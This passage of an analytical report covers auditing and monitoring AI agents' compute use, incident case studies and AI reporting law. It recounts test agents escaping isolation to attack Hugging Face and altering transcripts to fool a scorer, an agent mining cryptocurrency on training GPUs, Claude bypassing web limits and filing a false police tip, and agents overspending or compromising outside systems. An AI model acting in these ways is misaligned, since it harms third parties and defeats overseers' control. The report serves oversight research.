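Access like METR's could also support a direct audit of agent compute. The evaluator could start with the bills from cloud companies. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their hardware, so another company keeps a record of the machines they used. If the bills show many more accelerator-hours than the AI company's own job records, some jobs are missing from those records or some machines stood idle. The evaluator could then trace a random sample of jobs back to the credential and approval behind each one.

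The sample would not have to be large to reveal a serious problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate sample sizes for a different kind of audit, which tests whether researchers understand the work they are responsible for. The same formula applies here:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of items checked)

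If 5% of items have an error, checking 90 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 25% do, 17 are enough. In a compute audit, a job's chance of being sampled should be proportional to its machine-hours. Otherwise, an evaluator could check 90 small experiments and miss one mislabelled training run that used more compute than all of them combined. With this weighting, the error rate refers to machine-hours instead of jobs.

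Finding an error is much easier than measuring how common errors are. An evaluator who found five in a sample of 90 could conclude only that the true rate was probably between about 2% and 12%. The approval record also may not show whether the person who approved the job understood it. Bodkin and colleagues would test this by having the people responsible explain their work to auditors without help from AI. These interviews could distinguish considered approvals from routine ones, but they take too long to use on more than a small sample.

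### Audit levels and embedded evaluators

How much an evaluator can verify depends on the terms of access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, auditors at AAL-2 and above would have deep access for months. They would examine a company's systems and its governance, security and safety processes, and have the authority to interview staff about how those processes work in practice.

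METR's assessment resembled AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews, but METR examined a narrower question and had no guarantee that Anthropic would grant each request. Evaluators can also use AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, source code or staff. An audit of agent compute would need access to at least the development process and source code, because approval rules and job-submission software are part of the development process.

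Anthropic plans to make inside access permanent. In September 2026, it said it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics, including how the company allocates compute. A lasting presence would let evaluators check that definitions stay the same from month to month, and would make it harder for a company to choose an unusually favourable week to measure.

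Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic provided equipment and workspace but kept the right to require some redactions.

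Compute is one of the subjects most likely to stay confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. The company's solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. For agent compute, an evaluator could confirm the share of machine-hours that agents used without approval, without disclosing the total.

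Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, who has reasons to stay on good terms with the company. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess, but that does not remove the incentive to keep access.

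### Outside researchers' studies of usage data

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions study how customers use Claude without embedding their researchers in the company. Each institution designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, either Claude chats or Claude Code sessions. The researchers wrote questions for Anthropic's analysis tool and received only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse its models, but could not block results for being inconvenient. It also released the aggregate data.

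The studies covered subjects that the company might not have chosen. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and that more than half involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people's feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. METR compared how long coding tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

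None of the three studies measured compute, but researchers could measure it with similar data. If Anthropic added token counts and the approval setting to the Claude Code records, a researcher could calculate, without reading any conversations, what share of tokens Claude Code used under automatic approval. Anthropic's own study reported the share of sessions but not of tokens.

A sample of 250,000 conversations is more than enough to estimate the share of conversations with a typical feature. If 2% had the feature, sampling error would usually be less than 0.1 percentage points. Estimates of total tokens are less stable because a few very long sessions can account for most of the total. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of conversations in each study, but those conversations could account for a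 larger share of tokens if they were unusually long.

The programme's size is a more practical limit. Each dataset required legal and privacy review, and Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided whether to expand it. A government that wanted monthly figures would need a fixed set of questions the company could answer automatically, with outside researchers checking the method from time to time.

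### Token counts from routing services

Third parties can get some token data from routing services. OpenRouter, for example, forwards customers' requests to models from many companies and publishes token counts by model and by application. These counts come from a company that did not develop the models, and they report usage of competing developers' models in the same unit. For known coding agents, they also show roughly how use is changing.

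OpenRouter can measure only the requests that pass through it. Its figures leave out Claude Code subscribers who connect directly to Anthropic and companies that use Claude through AWS's Bedrock. Its customers may also be unusual, since a router is most useful to people who compare prices or switch models often. If the maker of one popular agent switched from OpenRouter to a direct contract with a model developer, OpenRouter's published total would fall even if use of the agent grew.

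Converting the counts into FLOP would require knowing the size of each model and the number of cached tokens. The counts also exclude triggered compute. An outsider can use them to compare the growth of agents on the same router, but not to estimate how much compute agents use worldwide.

### Company compute estimated from power and spending

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much hardware five AI developers have available, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, partly because Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and other products.

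Epoch AI usually estimates a company's compute from its electrical power where the company has disclosed it, and can use spending where it hasn't. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses spending to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. Press reports put the company's cloud spending at $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. From these totals, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended. At $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent, that would rent about 209,000 of them year-round, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

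Comparing the two methods gives an idea of how reliable they are. The estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 are close, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents based on power and 1.64 million based on spending, but those for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. The evidence on Anthropic in 2025 conflicts more. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

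Capacity is an upper limit on computing, and agents use an unknown share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products. Agents initiate computing in both halves, so their share can't be determined from this split. The H100-equivalent is also based on the peak speed in a chip's specifications, which real jobs rarely reach.

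The same work helps show how much traffic a developer's own logs could miss. Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from Claude models they hosted. Epoch AI assumes this was 20% to 40% of the total revenue from those services, which implies a total of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. It estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue, but the share could be considerably higher if the total is near the top of that range.

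Organizations other than the largest developers also use much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 at around 10% to 15%, and the combined share of the five leading developers at probably under half. If a customer's agent rents a cloud server to train a small model, estimates of AI developers' capacity would not include that job, even if one of those developers served the model the agent runs on.

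### Web traffic, GitHub and public documentation

Agents that visit websites leave traces on networks such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and publishes statistics on AI bots. The statistics can show how often bots that identify themselves visit the sites Cloudflare serves. But many AI bots are crawlers that collect text for training or search and aren't necessarily agents, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser may look like a person. Cloudflare also can't see the model calls behind a visit unless they pass through its services. An agent might load one page and then reason about it for an hour, or load a thousand pages with a simple script and almost no model use. Page requests are therefore poor evidence of compute, although they can reveal a sudden increase in agent activity on the web.

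GitHub shows some of what coding agents produce. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. This share measures how widely developers have adopted agents. A project with one small change by an agent counts the same as a project where agents work all day, so compute could have grown much faster or slower than the share. Public data also leaves out private repositories, where companies do most of their work, and code that agents wrote and then discarded. Some developers submit an agent's work under their own name without mentioning the agent.

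Public projects give outsiders a rare view of how people review agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Comment rates were far lower for accounts that run automated fleets. This supports the concern that people approve agents' work without examining it closely. But comments are an incomplete measure of attention, because a reviewer can read code carefully and find nothing to say, or discuss it elsewhere. Companies may also review their private code differently.

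The AI Agent Index, compiled by academic researchers, records what developers disclose about their agents, using public information and correspondence with the companies. It can help outsiders check whether a product has approval settings or whether its developer describes any monitoring. Its entries describe a product's design and documentation, so they don't count runs, tokens or machine-hours. If a developer's documentation doesn't mention a safeguard, readers can't tell from the Index whether the company lacks it or hasn't described it.

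### Combining two sources to bound an unknown quantity

Combining two incomplete sources can sometimes set limits on a quantity that neither measures. For example, no one has published how much hardware Anthropic uses for AI-led research, but Epoch AI has estimated the company's total capacity, and on one reading of Anthropic's July figures, AI-led work accounts for 12% of R&D compute. Estimating the hardware used also requires knowing R&D's share of total compute. Epoch AI says most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, so a cautious range for that share is 50% to 100%.

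The capacity estimate is for December 2025, but the 12% is for July 2026. The table assumes that capacity did not shrink between those dates and at most doubled.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 842,000 | 1,717,000 |
| Growth by July 2026 (assumed) | × 1 | × 2 |
| Share used for R&D | × 50% | × 100% |
| Share of R&D compute in AI-led work | × 12% | × 12% |
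| Hardware for AI-led research | about 51,000 | about 412,000 |

The upper figure is about eight times the lower one because capacity, growth and the R&D share each contribute a factor of about two. The capacity figures are the ends of a 90% interval, so the true value could lie outside the range. The calculation also assumes that AI-led jobs keep their chips as busy as other jobs do, and that Anthropic's classifier labelled the work correctly.

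On the other reading of the July figures, AI-led work could use anywhere from almost none to half of R&D compute. The upper limit would rise to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and there would be no useful lower limit. Better estimates of Anthropic's chips would not help much, but an embedded evaluator could settle which reading is right by confirming what the 12% refers to.

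## What incidents reveal about monitoring

Unlike usage statistics, incident reports can show which record first revealed that agents were doing something nobody wanted, how long that took and who found out. The best-documented cases range from an attack by hundreds of agents to one involving a single web form.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated anyway through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored their work. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes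 most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face.

Outsiders can only guess how much compute the attack used, partly because OpenAI had METR leave out some details about the length of the agents' transcripts. If each of the 700 agents produced 5 million tokens, a day's output for a very active agent, on the model with 100 billion active parameters from the earlier examples, they would have used 7 × 10^20 FLOP in total. At $15 per million tokens, that output would cost about $52,500. Even ten times as much compute would be less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of a frontier training run.

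The agents also used compute that OpenAI had already approved for the test. Those on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, so a monitor that tracked only total compute could easily have missed them.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic took down an internal server that supplied software packages. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Responders rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions, and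 testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and first broke into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took about two to five days. The company's software used a language model to sort through security telemetry and connect separate warning signs. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack from, but it could not tell which model had powered the agents.

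When Hugging Face submitted the attack logs to commercial hosted models as part of its investigation, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran its analysis agents on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, so no model provider could see this legitimate use of agents.

On 19 July, eight days after the first break-in, OpenAI received the alert that started its main response. The alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the activity at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received this alert and might have taken longer to discover its role.

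The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI learned during this exchange that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The matching credentials and account names linked the two investigations, which a comparison of compute totals could not have done.

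### Stopping the agents and reconstructing their actions

OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. It reported that all workloads using the research model's family had shut down by 23 July, and it ended training and inference for the model itself two days later. But on 29 July, it had to shut down another, low-traffic version from the same family. A complete list of running jobs, labelled by model, might have helped OpenAI find this version sooner. The company is now building tools to find and stop tests by workload, agent or task.

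OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding agents, to cover the training and evaluation of frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to recognise an attack after studying it, and the claim does not show how many false alarms staff would have to handle. The alert on 27 June worked, but the staff who received it let the run continue.

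Token counts for each task might have provided another warning. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had larger reasoning budgets. A monitor could therefore flag runs that keep using tokens long after successful attempts at similar tasks would have finished. Because it would also flag honest agents working on hard problems, a flag would be a reason to examine a run, not evidence of misconduct.

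METR's investigation shows how much work it takes to reconstruct such an event. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI supplied a fuller set for the last visit after METR pointed out gaps, but a small part of the agents' activity was still missing. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though these were often unreliable. METR used about $400,000 in free model access, including for its experiments, or roughly $300 per transcript.

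METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, usually to show a different command from the one that had run. The changes were small, and the agents made them to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reached its graders or monitors. The two accounts may refer to different records, but an analyst who relied only on the altered transcripts could assign machine time to the wrong command. The cloud company's job records or the host machine's logs would be a useful check.

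### Processors diverted to cryptocurrency mining

In a smaller case, agents misused the processors on which they were being trained. *Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an Alibaba model trained to work as an agent. One morning during ROME's development, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

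The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had used graphics processors for mining and opened a connection to an outside machine, although no task called for either.

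This is the clearest public example of triggered compute that no person requested. The paper does not report how many processors the agent diverted, for how long, or how much time passed before anyone noticed. Without those figures, nobody can compare the incident with the rest of the training run.

The researchers say their first warning did not come from the training curves. Accelerator-hours would not necessarily have revealed the mining either, because the team had already reserved the processors for training. The cloud bill might have been the same with or without mining, and a check for idle processors would have shown them in use. The firewall could detect the mining because mining software normally communicates with other machines. It would not have detected the agent using the processors for something that needed no outside connection.

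The matching timestamps are good evidence that the agent's code produced the traffic. It is less certain that the agent set out to mine, since it could have run software that contained a hidden miner. The researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but outsiders would need the detailed logs to check this. In response, the team sorted the incidents into categories and created training examples in which agents avoided unsafe actions.

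### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's October 2026 review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes much smaller actions, some of which involved US government websites. It groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing restricted data, and getting around limits on a web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every government agency involved.

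One action became public in more detail because the Philadelphia police complained. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police objected to the delay.

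The website had stored the tip since July, but neither its staff nor the police had reason to connect it to an AI model. Only someone with Anthropic's records could have made that connection. Anthropic published its figure of 100% monitoring coverage in September, while the police were still unaware of the tip. The figure may not have covered the run, or a monitor may have examined the run without raising an alarm. In either case, outsiders could not tell from the figure how long an unwanted action could remain unreported.

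Compute measurements would not have helped, because filling in one form probably uses a few cents of compute. Anthropic responded by changing its training. It also cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Cutting access should prevent similar actions in those tests, but many customers' agents need the live web, so providers still need ways to detect when those agents take such actions.

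### A cloud bill of $6,531

Compute was the main problem in a May 2026 case. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, although most DN42 members use small servers. The agent then applied its set-up instructions repeatedly, which created duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when a $6,531.30 card charge appeared. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

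Members of the network had noticed the agent earlier, when it proposed a change to the network's shared records, according to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by the network engineer Lan Tian. The proposal included details of the agent's AWS machines, so people with no access to the AWS account could see that the plan was excessive before the operator saw the cost. Some of them tried to confuse the agent and waste its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, so outsiders may have caused part of the bill. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours.

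The bill is a poor measure of the computing involved. At about $2 an hour each, the five planned servers would have cost around $240 for the day, less than 4% of the total. Duplicates, traffic and other services must account for most of the rest. The reduced bill would be even more misleading, because it is 29% of the original charge for the same activity. The servers had ordinary processors, so a monitor that counted only AI chips would have missed them.

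AWS recorded each server from the moment it started. The delay arose because nobody was watching those records and no limit stopped the agent. InfoQ argues that existing spending controls were designed for mistakes made at human speed. At its average rate of $272 an hour, this agent could have spent nearly $2,200 before an alert based on charges updated every eight hours had new data. A limit on the number or size of servers could have stopped the agent before the charges accumulated.

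### Surveys of companies that use agents

There is little reliable evidence on how many deployers can see or stop their agents' spending. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which found that most companies running agents had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. More than a third involved direct financial loss, but it is unclear whether that is a share of companies or of incidents.

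If 60% of companies had an incident and a third of those lost money, 20% of all companies had a loss. If the third refers to all companies, the share is about 33%. Cross doesn't give the sample size or the sponsor, or define an incident. The article also identifies Lan Tian as the agent's operator, while InfoQ describes Lan Tian as the engineer who documented the case. These are good reasons not to rely on Cross's summary for precise figures.

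Even a reliable figure for financial losses would not show whether companies could have seen the spending in time. It would be more useful to ask companies how soon they learn that an agent has started a machine, and whether they can stop all of the agent's jobs without cutting off their employees. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring products need particular care, because high incident counts help sell those products. Researchers could reduce this problem by drawing a random sample and asking respondents to check their answers against bills and alerts.

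### Which records raised the alarm

The cases differ widely in how much compute they used and how quickly someone noticed.

| Case | Resource used | Revealing record and its holder | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, discovery by the victim | Agents' inference, amount unknown; 41 dataset workers | Security telemetry, Hugging Face | About 2–5 days after the first break-in |
| Hugging Face, discovery of the source | Same | Account alert, OpenAI; matching credentials, both companies | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link |
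| ROME | Graphics processors, amount unknown | Firewall alerts, Alibaba Cloud | Unknown |
| False police tip | One agent task and a web form | Records of the run, Anthropic | 81 days until the police knew |
| DN42 scan | Five large servers, duplicates and traffic | Card charge, operator; server records, AWS | About 1 day |

The DN42 case was the only one in which a record of resource use alerted the person responsible. The other discoveries came from security alerts or from a company reviewing its own agents' actions. But compute records could have shown OpenAI which versions of its model were still running, and they could have shown how much training capacity ROME had lost. In these cases, they would have been more useful for measuring and stopping the activity than for discovering it.

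Delays also have several causes. In the DN42 case, a faster alert to the operator would have saved most of the money. At OpenAI, early alerts reached people who did not recognise how serious the activity was. In the case of the false tip, the police relied on Anthropic to find the action and tell them. Solving the last two problems requires someone with the authority to stop a run and a duty to notify the people affected, and collecting more telemetry would not solve them.

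### How many incidents remain undetected

A few known cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. For example, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for earlier break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three models that had compromised systems at three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

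The first search missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic came across the batch in August, while preparing material for METR's investigation of three incidents, and found a fourth that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic had discovered the other three only after OpenAI's disclosure, and without that disclosure all four might still be unknown.

The search eventually grew from 141,000 runs to 481 million transcripts, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, mainly because the larger search included so many other runs. Neither rate applies to customers' agents, which work under different conditions and usually have more safeguards.

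Companies also can't closely examine every transcript in a search this large. At METR's cost of about $300 per transcript, reviewing 481 million would cost more than $140 billion. This overstates the cost of an ordinary review, because the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were unusually long, but a company still has to rely on cheaper filters for most of its records. Four discoveries suggest about eight incidents if the filter detects half of them, or about 40 if it detects a tenth. Outsiders can't choose between these estimates without knowing the detection rate.

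Companies could estimate it by planting test incidents in their logs and counting how many their monitors find. Another option is to run two monitors independently on the same transcripts. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations:

estimated incidents = (found by first monitor × found by second monitor) / found by both

If one monitor finds 40 real incidents, the other finds 30, and 24 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 50. The monitors found 46 different incidents between them, so about four remain undetected. The formula assumes that the monitors find incidents independently of each other. Two language models may overlook the same subtle behaviour, which would make the estimate too low. Anthropic's discovery of the fourth incident can't provide such an estimate, because the second search covered transcripts that the first had missed.

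Anthropic has also reviewed its recent internal tests and added a real-time monitor. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The review found configuration errors that models had used, but none that led to a compromise of outside systems. In tests run with Anthropic's own isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden resources. This is useful evidence about those tests, but it is less reassuring if the automated monitors often miss escapes.

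Independent investigators could learn more about each known case. METR has called for investigations into which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether agents colluded and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. If investigators also published how many tokens and machine-hours each incident used, outsiders could compare their scale.

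The known cases are also likely to be the more conspicuous ones, discovered because a server failed, a firewall detected forbidden traffic or a large charge appeared on a card. An agent that stayed within its budget and used an approved service for an unapproved purpose might cause none of these signs, so the absence of reports about such agents is weak evidence that they are rare.

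## What the law requires to be reported and what it leaves out

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip, although none of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States required it to. The two main triggers in those laws are the amount of compute a developer used to train a model and serious harm or the risk of it. An agent can use a lot of compute without meeting either, and none of the laws requires a company to report compute just because an agent initiated its use.

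The table shows the main duties in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Training above 10^25 FLOP; serious incidents | European Commission: two weeks for the training notice; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the Code of Practice | A list of models, but not incident reports |
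| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logging duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Use in a listed field or regulated product | Companies keep logs for at least six months; authorities can request them | Nothing from the logs |
| California | In force | Critical safety incidents; risk assessments of internal use | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days; usually every three months | Anonymised incident data, yearly from 2027 |
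| New York | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | Department of Financial Services: 72 hours; usually every three months | Anonymised incident data, yearly from 2028 |
| Illinois | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Emergency management agency and Attorney General: 72 hours for incidents; summaries usually every three months | Anonymised incident data, yearly from 2029; redacted audit reports |

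### Training thresholds and incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers must also document their training compute and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that amendments adopted in the summer also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

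Ordinary inference, such as agents writing code for a company's website, does not count towards the threshold, but a recital to the Act says that generating synthetic training data does. If an AI company has agents write training data for its next model, the compute they use is part of that model's total. Suppose the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform used 3 × 10^22 FLOP a day, as in the earlier estimate. If they spent a month writing training data, they would add about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the threshold.

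Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance, signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

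Under the Code, the attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach if the rules cover the model behind it. It is unclear whether they cover an unreleased research model. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but one of its recitals says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

### Logs for high-risk systems

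The Act's logging rules come closest to requiring telemetry. Developers must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically. The companies that control the logs must keep them for at least six months, much longer than Microsoft keeps its activity logs.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

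Even then, the logs will contain little information about compute. They must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so a company could comply without recording tokens or machine-hours. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but it is not on the list of high-risk uses, so most coding agents will not need the logs. The logs also stay with the companies unless an authority requests them.

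### Incident reports in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving such a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

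Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. They are death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury resulting from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

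The attack on Hugging Face could probably qualify only as deception, since there are no reports of deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. OpenAI's agents altered transcripts to fool the automatic scorer during a test of hacking skill rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is different from subverting the company's controls, or that the behaviour did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The model's training compute would also need to exceed the law's threshold, and outsiders do not know how much was used.

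The threshold may exclude many current models. Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If they also fall below it under the statute's counting method, Anthropic has no duty to report critical incidents involving them, although the law encourages it to. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the EU's threshold but below California's, which New York and Illinois also adopted.

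Any member of the public can also report an incident. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for this purpose, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. However, Cal OES must review reports from developers but not those from the public.

### Summaries of internal use

Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This is California's only routine reporting duty specifically for internal use, and it covers only risk, so a company could comply without stating how many agents it runs, how much compute they use or whether they can start training jobs on their own.

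The public does not see these summaries, which, like the incident reports, are exempt from the state's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but amendments removed that duty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Office must include anonymised information about incidents in its yearly report, but it has no such duty for the summaries.

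Companies must separately publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The framework may be more informative about agents because it must address the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Still, companies can describe their approach in general terms and remove details to protect trade secrets or security. They must explain each removal as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

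### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, even if it is not yet certain.

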